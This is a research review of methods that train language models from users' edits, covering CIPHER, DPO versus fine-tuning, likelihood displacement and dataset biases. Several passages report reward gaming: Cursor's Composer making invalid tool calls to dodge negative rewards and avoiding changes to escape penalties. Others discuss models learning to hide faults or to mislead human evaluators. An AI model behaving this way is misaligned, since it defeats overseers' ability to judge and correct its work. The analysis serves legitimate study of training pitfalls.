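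1. It finds the one or five past documents most similar to the new one.
2. If it uses five, GPT-4 merges their descriptions into one.
3. GPT-4 writes a draft, with the description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the draft.
5. If the edit is large enough, GPT-4 compares the two versions and writes a description that explains the changes. Otherwise, CIPHER stores the description it has just used.

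Without the last rule, GPT-4 would infer from an unchanged draft that the user has no preferences, when the draft may have gone unchanged because it followed them. But the rule treats an unchanged draft as approval. If Anna leaves a stiff email alone because she is in a hurry, CIPHER will store the description that produced it and may use it again.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarizing documents and writing emails from notes. They invented a hidden preference for each of five kinds of document and four kinds of notes. Summaries of Wikipedia pages, for example, had to be brief and use bullet points, while news summaries had to be playful stories for young children. They didn't tell the system which kind of document it had received.

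GPT-4 also simulated the user. The researchers had it first judge whether a draft met the hidden preference, then edit the draft only if it didn't. Without this check, GPT-4 edited every draft, even those that already met the preference.

The table shows the total edit distance over 200 documents, in tokens (words or word fragments). Both versions of CIPHER use five past documents, but they measure similarity with different language models, MPNET and BERT.

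| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, updated continually | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt, no description | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER with MPNET | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| CIPHER with BERT | 35,811 | 8,391 |
| True preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Gao and colleagues report that CIPHER reduced edits by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, but each figure comes from a different version of the system. Even the better version for each task needed about five times as much editing as a system that knew the true preference. Using a single description of the user's preferences for all documents made the summaries worse than no learning, probably because a style that suits one kind of document makes another worse.

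Some of the inferred descriptions were accurate. CIPHER's descriptions soon mentioned the bullet points in the Wikipedia summaries. In the researchers' movie review examples, though, the required question-and-answer format appears only in later descriptions. For a more systematic test, the researchers checked whether each description was closer to the correct hidden preference than to the others. CIPHER passed this test for 48% to 57% of the summaries, where chance would give 20%, and for 36% to 49% of the emails, where chance would give 25%. The version with the fewest email edits had the lowest score, so fewer edits didn't always come with a better description of the user's taste.

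In a small check with real people, three participants edited 20 summaries, some from CIPHER and some from the system that knew the hidden preference. They were told the preference and had to leave alone any summary that already followed it. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, and 77% of the others. Their total edit distance for CIPHER's summaries averaged 211. If half of the summaries came from CIPHER, that is about 21 tokens per summary, compared with about 165 for GPT-4, the simulated user. People may therefore edit much less than the simulated user even when they apply the same preference. The check couldn't show whether CIPHER can learn people's own tastes, since the participants were following someone else's.

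### Three kinds of feedback in one edit

Dipendra Misra, one of Gao's coauthors, later worked with other researchers on training the model itself. Their paper, *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, points out that one edit supplies three kinds of feedback, which are a target text for fine-tuning, a preference pair for DPO, and an edit cost that measures the size of the correction. A developer can use the edit cost to train a model to write drafts that need less editing.

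To compare the three, Misra and colleagues needed an assumption about how people edit. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a user who receives draft $y$ for request $x$ turns it into $y'$. The assumption, which they call the balance equation, is

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_*(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_*$ is the ideal model, which keeps the expected edit cost low while staying close to the model that wrote the drafts. If the ideal model is three times as likely to write "Switch off the device" as "The device must be switched off", users must be three times as likely to change the passive to the command as the reverse.

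The equation justifies using DPO on edit pairs. A pair of texts can arise in two ways, because either text could have been the draft and the other the edited version. If the balance equation holds, the probability that $y'$ is the edited version is

$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \sigma\left(\frac{c(x,y) - c(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

where $c(x,y)$ is the average edit cost of draft $y$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting. (The paper leaves out $\beta$ in this step.) This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with a text's score rising as its edit cost falls. In this theory, a text that people prefer is one that they would edit less.

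Misra and colleagues also assume that a user has at least probability $\gamma$ of turning any draft directly into the best possible text. Under both assumptions, editing shrinks the gap between the drafts and the ideal model's output to at most a fraction $1 - \gamma$ of its original size. At most a fifth of the gap remains if $\gamma$ is 0.8, but up to nine tenths may remain if it is 0.1.

They prove one theorem for each kind of feedback:

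- **Fine-tuning:** With enough data, the model can become about as good as the edited texts, but the guarantee still allows for the gap that remains between them and the ideal. More edits of the same quality don't reduce this gap.
- **DPO:** With enough pairs, the model can get as close to the ideal as the developer wants, however small $\gamma$ is. This requires the balance equation to hold and the pairs to cover the kinds of text the model might write.
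- **Learning from the cost:** The model can also get as close as the developer wants, and the theorem doesn't need the balance equation. It needs fewer examples if the original model already writes good texts fairly often and the edit cost follows a simple pattern.

Partial edits hurt fine-tuning more than DPO. Suppose every draft email has a stiff greeting and an unnecessary paragraph, and the user fixes only one of the two, chosen at random. About half of the edited emails will still have the stiff greeting and the rest will still have the extra paragraph, so a model fine-tuned on them will repeat each fault about half the time. DPO instead trains the model to prefer each edited email to its draft. No pair favors either fault, so the model can learn to avoid both, even though every email it has seen has at least one.

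### Users who fix everything and users who fix part

Misra and colleagues tested these predictions on Gao's two tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, wrote 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails, and a larger model, Qwen3 32B, simulated two kinds of user. The "strong" user edited each draft to meet the whole hidden preference. The "weak" user edited for only some parts of it, chosen at random, so it might make a summary brief but leave out the required emotion.

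The researchers trained a separate model on each user's edits and tested every model with the strong user on 200 new documents. The table shows the average edit distance divided by draft length. The column headings show whose edits the models learned from.

| Method | Summaries: strong | Summaries: weak | Emails: strong | Emails: weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
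| Fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| EarlyEnsemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| LateEnsemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, fine-tuning nearly halved the edit cost when the training edits came from the strong user but barely helped when they came from the weak one. This fits the theory, although the three runs behind the 0.93 figure varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.19. On emails, partial edits made little difference to either method.

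With the weak user's edits, DPO did better than fine-tuning, as the theory suggests. But a model trained with DPO on the strong user's edits produced summaries that needed more editing than the untrained model's. The theorems don't explain this, since they limit how bad a result can be under ideal conditions and don't predict which method will do better. Misra and colleagues found that models trained with DPO tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off the repetitions before measuring, but the same instability may have harmed the rest of the text.

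The last two rows combine methods. EarlyEnsemble trains one model on the DPO and fine-tuning losses together. On summaries it was far better than either method alone, but with the weak user's edits it hardly improved the emails. LateEnsemble keeps all three trained models and chooses one for each new document. It favors the model with the lowest average edit cost so far but sometimes tries the others in case they are better. LateEnsemble was never the best method in the table but never far behind. Its largest shortfall from the best method averaged 0.159, almost the same as EarlyEnsemble's 0.161. The researchers didn't test learning from the cost alone because it was hard to implement.

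The researchers repeated the test with Llama 3.3 70B as the user. Partial edits still hurt fine-tuning on summaries, raising its cost from 0.49 to 0.77, but DPO lost its advantage, with a cost of 0.78 when trained on the weak user's edits. The evidence that partial edits hurt fine-tuning is therefore more consistent than the evidence that DPO solves the problem.

The weak user is also an unusually helpful partial editor, because it leaves out different parts of the preference each time, so every part appears in some training pairs. A tired person is more likely to skip whatever takes the most work. If Anna often replaces a word but never rewrites a stiff email, her edits will never show that she wants a friendlier tone, so DPO can't learn it from them.

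### What happens when some edits take more effort?

Uneven effort also affects the balance equation. Suppose a summary can include or omit a ten-word sentence, and Ben likes both versions equally. Deleting the sentence costs him 1 unit of effort, but typing it costs 10. If each unit takes 0.2 points off the value of a version, the effort-cost model gives

$$\frac{q(\text{short} \mid \text{long})}{q(\text{long} \mid \text{short})} \approx \frac{e^{-0.2 \times 1}}{e^{-0.2 \times 10}} = e^{1.8} \approx 6$$

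Ben has no preference, but he comes out about six times as likely to shorten the summary as to lengthen it. This calculation leaves out the normalizing terms, which make the probabilities for each draft add up to 1. If we include them and the two versions are his only options, he shortens 45% of the long drafts and lengthens 12% of the short ones, so the ratio is just under four.

According to the balance equation, the ideal model should then write the short version about four times as often. The equation can still hold here, because the ideal model is defined by how little people edit its drafts, and Ben edits short drafts less often. But a developer would be wrong to take the result as Ben's taste. This bias would disappear if adding the sentence took the same effort as deleting it.

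The usual edit distance hides the problem because it counts ten deleted words and ten inserted words equally. Misra and colleagues give an example of a user who satisfies the balance equation, but the example counts every edit equally, whatever its size.

### Fewer edits or happier users?

Both papers aim to reduce how much users edit in total. But users may make few edits either because they are satisfied or because they have given up on improving the drafts. In experiments for *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers had to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Their edits were "much rarer and smaller" than the researchers had expected. The researchers also asked the writers whether they preferred the AI paragraph or one they had written themselves. Developers could ask a similar question to find out whether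 users who make few edits are satisfied with the drafts.

A model may also learn to avoid corrections without doing better work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the software company Cursor trains Composer, a model that edits users' code, on users' responses. The company can release a new version every five hours. At one point, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky changes, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It began to make far fewer changes, and Cursor had to adjust the reward.

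Cursor tracks users' complaints as well as their corrections. In a comparison on live users, changes made by its Composer model stayed in the code 2.28% more often after training on this feedback, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also responded 10.3% faster, which may account for some of the drop in complaints. Composer learns from all its users together, so the results don't show whether it can learn one person's taste.

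### Do simulated users edit like people?

Nearly all the evidence for PRELUDE and the methods in Misra's paper comes from language models that play the user. In their May 2026 study, Marmonier and colleagues also compared how people and models edit drafts by human translators. Human post-editors changed 52.2% of the segments. Six language models, told to edit only "if necessary", changed 87% to 99%. (Another part of the paper puts the human figure at 42.8%, which makes the difference even larger.)

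The Qwen3 models left only 1% to 3% of the segments unchanged, and Misra and colleagues used one of them, Qwen3 32B, to simulate users. The comparison isn't exact, because the simulated users had specific preferences to apply, while the translation models had only a general instruction to improve quality.

People and models also tended to edit different passages. The human post-editors were slightly more likely to change literal translations than free ones, with a correlation of only 0.03. The models leaned weakly the other way, with correlations of at most about 0.1. Still, an assistant trained on a model's edits may learn which passages the model would change instead of which ones the user would.

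Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested a simplified version of PRELUDE with human and simulated users. GPT-4o summarized short Wikipedia articles, and the user revised the summaries for an assigned audience, such as young children watching television or busy managers. One system put the last five edits in the prompt, another kept a running list of inferred preferences, and a third didn't learn from the edits.

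Gröner and Chiou compared two systems that learn from a user's edits with a third that doesn't. When GPT-4o also played the user, both learning systems beat the third after one edited summary, then stopped improving. The researchers then had people revise ten summaries each. Putting past edits in the prompt didn't significantly reduce the revision needed by the end. Keeping a running list did, but only eight people used that system, and all of them seemed simply to cut sentences. Gröner and Chiou concluded that neither learning system had helped.

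This may be partly because people and GPT-4o edited differently. The summaries that people edited for children averaged 88 tokens, compared with 157 for GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's edits also followed a more consistent style, which made its preferences easier to infer. In one case, the system correctly recorded that a person had shortened the summary a lot, but not the lengths, and its later summaries were no shorter.

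The size of an edit was also a poor guide to how much the participant disliked the summary. Participants rated each summary's suitability before editing it, and although they tended to edit lower-rated summaries more heavily, the correlation between rating and edit distance was only −0.32.

This experiment is weak evidence against CIPHER itself because the systems didn't select descriptions from similar documents, and participants wrote for an assigned audience instead of following their own taste. Participants were also told not to spend too long on each summary. Of the 64 people who finished, Gröner and Chiou excluded 18 for working too fast and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. Excluding fewer people led to similar conclusions. Still, the experiment shows that a method that seems effective with a simulated user can fail with people.

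### Can people make a draft sound like themselves?

An assistant can learn a user's personal style from their edits only if the edits show that style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 81 people writing texts whose style mattered to them, such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. Participants wrote some texts alone. For the others, they supplied details, received a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini, and edited it to match their own style.

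The researchers measured style with a program that converts texts into numbers and tends to give similar values to texts by the same author. Editing moved the drafts' style closer to that of the participants' unaided writing. The edited texts were also closer to the writer's own style than to other people's, so the edits contained information about individuals as well as making the text sound more human.

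Many of the changes were small. People replaced "cozy" with "comfortable" and "assistance" with "help", or switched to British spelling. One cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Others added clichés, such as "She will forever be a part of our lives", so an assistant that assumed everyone dislikes clichés would have misjudged their tastes.

Even so, the edited texts remained much closer in style to the model's writing than to the participants' own. The participants didn't seem to notice, since they said the edited texts represented their style just as well as the texts they had written alone. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.24 with the program's measurements. They may have overlooked features of the model's style, or the program may have measured features they didn't care about.

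If people don't care about the remaining differences, an assistant can satisfy them without fully matching their unaided style. If they overlook the differences, their edits will never teach it to write as they do, and friends who know their writing might notice. Baumler and colleagues didn't test this with readers. Participants also used invented details and wrote different kinds of text with and without a draft, which may have made the edited texts seem less like their own writing.

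Most participants liked the process. When asked how they would prefer to write such texts in future, 58 chose to edit a draft, 20 to write alone and 3 to use a draft unedited.

### Which edits are personal?

Some edits depend on information that the assistant never had. If Anna changes "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" because a colleague has just phoned, the assistant can't learn anything about her tastes from the edit. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analyzed 30,000 notes that software had drafted from recorded medical visits and clinicians had then edited. They estimate that more than 45% contained at least one edit that the software's inputs didn't support. A model trained on such edits may learn to invent details.

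The researchers couldn't publish the notes, so they created similar data. Small language models drafted summaries of hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match the content and style of summaries by real clinicians. Fine-tuning on all the edits made the models cover more of what clinicians had written but made them less faithful to the patients' records. Nurse practitioners compared the results for ten patients and judged the untrained model's summary better supported by the records in eight cases. When the researchers removed the unsupported edits before training, the new summaries were at least as well supported in nine of the ten.

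Edits that reflected personal taste, such as a preference for bullet points, certain abbreviations, or a particular order of medical problems, were harder to identify. GPT-5.5 labeled edits as either personal or suited to clinicians in general, but its labels matched the experts' on only 13 of 25 edits, about the number expected by chance. The experts were unanimous on only 16. When the researchers removed the edits labeled personal as well, two of the three models matched the clinicians' summaries less closely, so some of those edits were probably useful to everyone.

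Jeong and colleagues also object that PRELUDE's simulated edits aren't based on how people really edit. Their own training edits are simulated too, although they modeled these on the real notes. Nurse practitioners checked 25 of the edits and judged them all reasonable.

If an assistant serves only Anna, mistaking a general correction for a personal taste does little harm, since she wants both kinds of edit. Mistaking a client's house rule for her taste is a bigger risk. CIPHER reduces it by reusing descriptions only for similar documents, but that won't help if two clients send her the same kind of manual.

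## How do effort and missed errors distort a dataset built from edits?

Like house rules, editors' habits can distort a dataset of edits. Editors leave most passages alone, miss faults in some of those, and often change only a word or two in the rest. Each habit affects training differently.

### Passages nobody changed

Preference optimization uses only drafts that someone changed. Fine-tuning also uses unchanged drafts as targets, which treats them as if the editor had approved them.

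Berger and colleagues kept unchanged segments in their training data because fine-tuning and dCPO can use them. These segments made up 56.7% of the Russian examples but only 6.4% of the German ones. In Russian, fine-tuning used all 9,290 examples, while IPO used only 4,027. Any comparison of these two methods on these data therefore also compares training with and without unchanged segments.

The table applies a developer's three options to the earlier invented example of 1,000 passages, in which the editor left 780 unchanged, including 150 that were faulty.

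| Treatment of unchanged passages | Result in the example | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 220 passages remain, and 68% of their drafts were faulty, compared with 30% of all drafts | Drafts look worse than they are |
| Count them as approved | 150 of the 780 "approved" passages are faulty | Drafts look better than they are |
| Count them as unknown | Each has an estimated 81% chance of being sound | Depends on the estimate |

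Dropping unedited drafts from the training data should make an editing model change too much, since it then has no examples of drafts that need no work, but this doesn't always happen. NVIDIA's editing model often returned answers unchanged, although none of its human editors had done so.

Dropping examples can also create a loophole. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor at first discarded examples in which its Composer model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never receive a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

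Counting unchanged passages as unknown is the most accurate option, but the developer needs to know how often editors miss faults, and the only way to find out is to have someone recheck a sample. Berger and colleagues didn't compare the three treatments, so their results don't show how much the choice matters.

### Faults in the chosen text

In the same example, the editor tries to repair half of the 300 faulty passages. Even if every repair succeeds, 15% of the passages in the edited text are still faulty, and fine-tuning on that text teaches the model to reproduce the faults. Preference optimization largely ignores a fault that appears in both the draft and the edit, so it neither teaches nor removes it.

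Theorists differ on the consequences. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen texts limits DPO, so a developer shouldn't expect a model to write much better than those texts. But the DPO theorem in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* allows for partial edits if the pairs cover the kinds of text the model might write.

Missed errors can break that condition. In the study with planted errors, nobody caught three of the wrong acronyms. When an error is missed like this, no pair contains the correction, so neither fine-tuning nor DPO on the edits can teach it to a model.

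Research on noisy preference data offers limited help. Jeong and colleagues note that one line of this research models noise only as flipped labels, where the annotator picked the worse text. When an editor fixes one fault and misses another, the label is still correct because the edited text is better than the draft, but the edited text is a poor one to imitate. Jeong and colleagues therefore caution against assuming that every clinician's edit is a suitable target, an assumption they find in Yao and colleagues' work on medical notes.

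### How can DPO make the correction less likely?

Comparing two nearly identical texts causes a separate problem. The table gives invented probabilities for the word that follows "The device must be switched off", before training and for two possible outcomes of training.

| Next word | Before training | Intended outcome | Unwanted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "before" (chosen) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
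| "after" (rejected) | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Any other word | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.78 |

In both outcomes, "before" is ten times as likely as "after". The DPO loss depends only on that ratio, so with $\beta = 0.1$ it falls from 0.69 to 0.58 either way. Yet in the unwanted outcome, training halves the model's probability of writing the correct word. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024).

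One cause is the logarithm in the loss, which *Rethinking DPO* (2025) says amplifies the effect of the rejected text. Halving the probability of the rejected word "after" from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the loss as much as doubling the probability of its correction, "before", from 0.40 to 0.80. A model can therefore keep lowering the loss without making the correction any more likely.

Razin and colleagues trace another cause of displacement to how models represent words. A model scores each possible next word by multiplying numbers that represent the context by numbers that represent the word. Suppose a single number records how strongly a word expresses agreement, with 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". To favor "No" over "Never", training shifts the context's number by the difference between theirs, −2 − (−3) = 1, toward agreement. The scores then change by 2, −2 and −3, so "No" gains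 on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. Real models use thousands of numbers, and training also adjusts the words' own numbers in a way that helps "No", so displacement isn't inevitable.

Razin and colleagues observed this effect in small models that had to output one word of agreement or disagreement with a statement. They trained each model with DPO on a single statement and averaged the results over ten runs.

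| Model | Trained to prefer | Largest fall in the preferred word's probability | Gained probability despite a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | None listed |

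In the last row, the displacement was harmless because the probability went to variants such as "yes" in lower case. Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to long outputs, multiple training examples or limited model capacity, but it occurred even with one statement and one-word answers. IPO, the method Berger and colleagues used, had similar effects.

The same thing happened in a more realistic test, when the researchers trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For more than 70% of the requests, both the chosen and the rejected answer were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

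### Are small edits the dangerous ones?

In 2024, Pal and colleagues suggested that pairs with a small edit distance cause displacement. If so, most edit pairs would be at risk. Razin and colleagues tested this by training models on sets of 512 pairs with different degrees of similarity, and found that edit distance did not predict displacement. A measure based on the model's internal representations did. If $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the sums of these representations over the chosen and rejected texts, the measure is

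$$\text{CHES} = s_w \cdot s_l - \lVert s_w \rVert^2$$

Pairs with higher CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity) scores caused more displacement, and in the highest-scoring pairs, the rejected text was often the longer one. If an editor only cuts the end of a draft, and the cut words contribute $e$, then $s_l = s_w + e$ and the CHES formula gives a score of $s_w \cdot e$. If the editor only adds an ending that contributes $e$, the score is $-s_w \cdot e$. Products like $s_w \cdot e$ are nearly always positive in the models Razin and colleagues examined, so cuts should be more likely than additions to cause displacement. The researchers didn't test this on edit pairs, and their data came from general chat, where few pairs are likely to be as close as a draft and its correction.

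The best direct evidence on edit pairs is the German experiment by Berger and colleagues, in which IPO alone made both texts less likely. They also suspect that IPO's fixed target suits some pairs badly. With their setting of $\beta = 0.1$, the log-probability gap has to grow by 5, so the edited text must become $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely relative to the draft. If the texts differ only in "before" and "after", that one word has to account for the whole change, whereas a change spread evenly over seven words would need a factor of only about 2 for each.

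### Can a different loss prevent displacement?

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty whenever the chosen text becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_w - g_l - \lambda \max(0, -g_w)\,]\big)$$

Here $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the changes in the log-probability of the chosen and rejected texts relative to the reference model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the safety instruction, with $\lambda = 5$, the intended outcome still has a loss of 0.58, but the loss of the unwanted one rises to 0.75. This is higher than the loss before training, so training no longer pushes the model toward the unwanted outcome.

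*DPO-Shift* (2025) instead multiplies the rejected text's score by a factor between 0 and 1, which reduces how strongly training pushes that score down. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The new loss reduced displacement and was competitive with DPO, but the main tests covered only one model and one dataset.

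These fixes can do more harm than good. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared several of them in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* by training Llama-3-8B on general chat data. GPT-4.1 then judged the models' answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Training method | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| None after fine-tuning | 3.7% |
| DPO | 9.4% |
| DPO-Positive | 4.5% |
| DPO plus a fine-tuning term | 4.3% |
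| DPO on 90% of pairs, selected by CHES score | 8.1% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% |

MixDPO applies DPO to pairs with clearly different ratings and fine-tunes on the chosen text of the rest. But two texts with similar ratings don't necessarily have similar wording. When its developers sorted the pairs by how similar the texts were instead, MixDPO scored 8.8%, slightly below DPO. With edit pairs, fine-tuning on the most similar ones would also teach the model any faults the editor had missed.

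Displacement often does little harm in chat, where many answers to a question can be good, but it matters more when few answers are right. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Correcting a wrong date, or a wrong "after" in a safety instruction, is closer to solving a mathematics problem than to chat because few answers are right.

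*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) avoids the comparison by training only on the corrected words, given the text up to the point of failure. For the first editor's correction, the model would learn to write "before" after "switched off". This doesn't directly train the model on the rest of the sentence, but it also doesn't explicitly train it to avoid "after". The paper leaves a comparison with DPO to future work.

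### Shortcuts to the chosen text

In an edit pair, the chosen text is always the one a person has edited. A model can therefore learn to tell the texts apart by features unrelated to quality. If editors usually switch to British spelling or shorten the draft, the model can identify the chosen text by its spelling or length alone. Models also rely on length when they learn from other kinds of feedback. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study in which a model trained on Stack Exchange votes wrote longer answers of lower quality.

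*Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when every chosen text comes from a person. The study used contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which combines a fine-tuning loss with a version of DPO that has no reference model. The chosen translation always came from the same source, and the rejected one scored lower on an automatic quality metric. The table shows the trained models' scores on that metric.

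| Source of the chosen translations | Into English: fine-tuning | Into English: CPO | From English: fine-tuning | From English: CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator | 88.0 | 82.0 | 92.4 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 92.0 | 90.5 |
| The model itself | 88.2 | 87.9 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

The untrained model scored 87.8 and 91.9. CPO with human translations as the chosen texts made it clearly worse, while fine-tuning on the same translations helped slightly. The drop is consistent with the model learning marks of human origin, but the researchers didn't examine which features it learned, and displacement or another instability could also explain the result.

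Edits may carry less of this risk than independent translations because they keep much of the machine's wording. Berger and colleagues' version of CPO raised quality scores in both languages. In their early tests, preference optimization lowered word overlap with reference translations, but they saw no clear loss of quality.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues largely avoided the problem by taking both texts from the model's own output. Developers who use human edits can't do that, but they can compare two edits of the same draft. NVIDIA's researchers paired edits that followed the annotators' comments with edits that didn't. People had worked on both texts in each pair, so human origin didn't distinguish the better one.

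### Whose taste does the model learn?

If a few people make most of the optional changes, their tastes influence the dataset most. Two of the faster French translators in de Almeida's 2013 study made 26 and 95 preferential edits to the same text. In a dataset of just their work, the second would supply 79% of such edits. Fine-tuning weights every segment equally, but preference optimization ignores unchanged segments, which gives heavy editors even more influence.

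A firm's rules can have the same effect. The SAP experiment showed that a model can learn one company's terms from edits, as intended, but favoring those terms would be a fault in a model that also translates for other companies. Berger and colleagues' Russian data and test sentences both came from the translation of Microsoft Office, so the results can't show whether the model applied Microsoft's conventions elsewhere.

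Researchers would have to train a model on one organization's edits and test it on another's to learn whether the results transfer. Until they do, the safest use of such data is to train a model for the people who made the edits. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to organizations whose code differs from the general pattern.

### Does a low edit cost reward hidden faults?

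A developer who uses edit cost as a reward trains the model to write drafts that people change less. The reward counts only the faults that people notice. If an editor notices fault $i$ with probability $d_i$ and repairs it with $c_i$ edits, the expected cost of these repairs is

$$\sum_i d_i c_i$$

Suppose a draft gives the wrong dose of a drug, which editors notice half the time and fix with one edit. This error adds 0.5 to the expected number of edits. A stiff sentence that editors notice nine times in ten and fix with four edits adds 3.6. If a model is trained to reduce expected edits, smoothing the sentence improves its score about seven times as much as correcting the dose. Making the wrong dose harder to notice would also improve its score.

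A model trained on edits could plausibly learn to hide faults, since the students in the 2026 fluency study missed a larger share of the errors in the more idiomatic draft. But that experiment didn't train a model on the edits. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* describes a method for learning from cost alone but doesn't run it. Cursor trained Composer on live users' responses and found two loopholes, the broken tool calls and the unnecessary questions, but it doesn't report that Composer learned to hide faults.

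Jackson and colleagues argue that loopholes are harder to exploit in live use than in a simulation because people who need working code are less forgiving. Each attempt to exploit one then works like a bug report. This is a good argument for failures that users notice, but unnoticed faults produce no report. They also expect users to judge whole tasks as agents work for longer, which could expose some faults that a quick look at one edit would miss.

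The closest experimental evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, who trained models with rewards meant to imitate human evaluation. They then asked people to judge the answers within three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten for a computer program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In one test, people accepted 65.1% of the trained model's wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training. Some of the programs became harder to read, and some passed all the evaluators' tests despite being partly wrong.

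Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found major bugs that they say made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. In the full critique on ICLR Blogposts, they call their experimental evidence partial but argue that the bugs alone cast doubt on the conclusions.

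The LessWrong version of the critique adds that feedback from annotators differs in important ways from feedback from users. Edits made in ordinary work are user feedback, so this dispute can't settle what training on edit cost would do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a feedback loop can form even if no developer intends it. In this loop, tired reviewers accept fluent output, training on their approval reinforces that kind of output, and later reviewers find faults even harder to catch. The paper doesn't measure this effect.

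### Which distortions have the best evidence?

The table ranks the distortions from best to least evidenced and shows which uses of an edit (target, pair or cost) each one harms.

| Distortion | State of the evidence | Uses it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement in similar pairs | Researchers have observed it in training, including on edit pairs | Pair |
| Missed faults in the chosen text | Many studies measure missed errors; simulations show that partial edits harm fine-tuning | Mainly target; also cost |
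| Tastes of a few editors or one firm | Editors differ widely, and a model has learned one firm's terms; harm elsewhere is untested | Target, pair and cost |
| Selection from unchanged text | Researchers have measured its extent; Cursor's loophole shows the danger of discarding examples | Target, pair and cost |
| Shortcuts | Training on human translations failed, but the cause is uncertain and the texts weren't edits | Mainly pair |
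| Reward for hidden faults | It follows from how editors behave; the closest training evidence is disputed | Cost |

The ranking orders these problems by the evidence for them, not by how dangerous they are. A developer can detect displacement during training because it shows up in the model's probabilities. If training rewarded hidden faults, people would make fewer edits, which would look like success.

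## What can post-editing methods add to the collection of preference data?

Fewer edits can mean that the drafts are better or that their faults are harder to notice, so a developer has to collect other evidence along with the edits. Translation researchers have already developed most of the methods for doing this.

### A collection procedure

The table turns these methods into a procedure for collecting edits to any kind of draft.

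| What the developer does | What this helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| Log the time, keystrokes and pauses for each change | How much work the change took |
| Randomly vary the instructions, or the effort an edit takes, on the same drafts | How many changes depend on the instructions or the effort |
| Give each draft to several editors | Which changes editors share and which are individual |
| Mix in sound passages written by people | How often editors change text that needs no change |
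| Mix in passages with planted errors | How often editors miss faults |
| Ask for the reason for a change | Whether the editor was fixing an error, following a rule or suiting their own taste |
| Have other people compare the draft, the edit and a fresh version without knowing which is which | Whether readers prefer the edit to the draft, and whether a better version was possible |

Logging is the step that takes the least effort because software does it in the background. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged chatbot answers while the interface recorded their actions. Each judgment took just under a minute on average, and the recording added no time. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) also recorded which words people moved the mouse over as they read two answers. A similar record of editing could help distinguish passages an editor read and left alone from passages the editor never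 looked at. It would be a rough guide, since people barely pause on words like "a" and "the".

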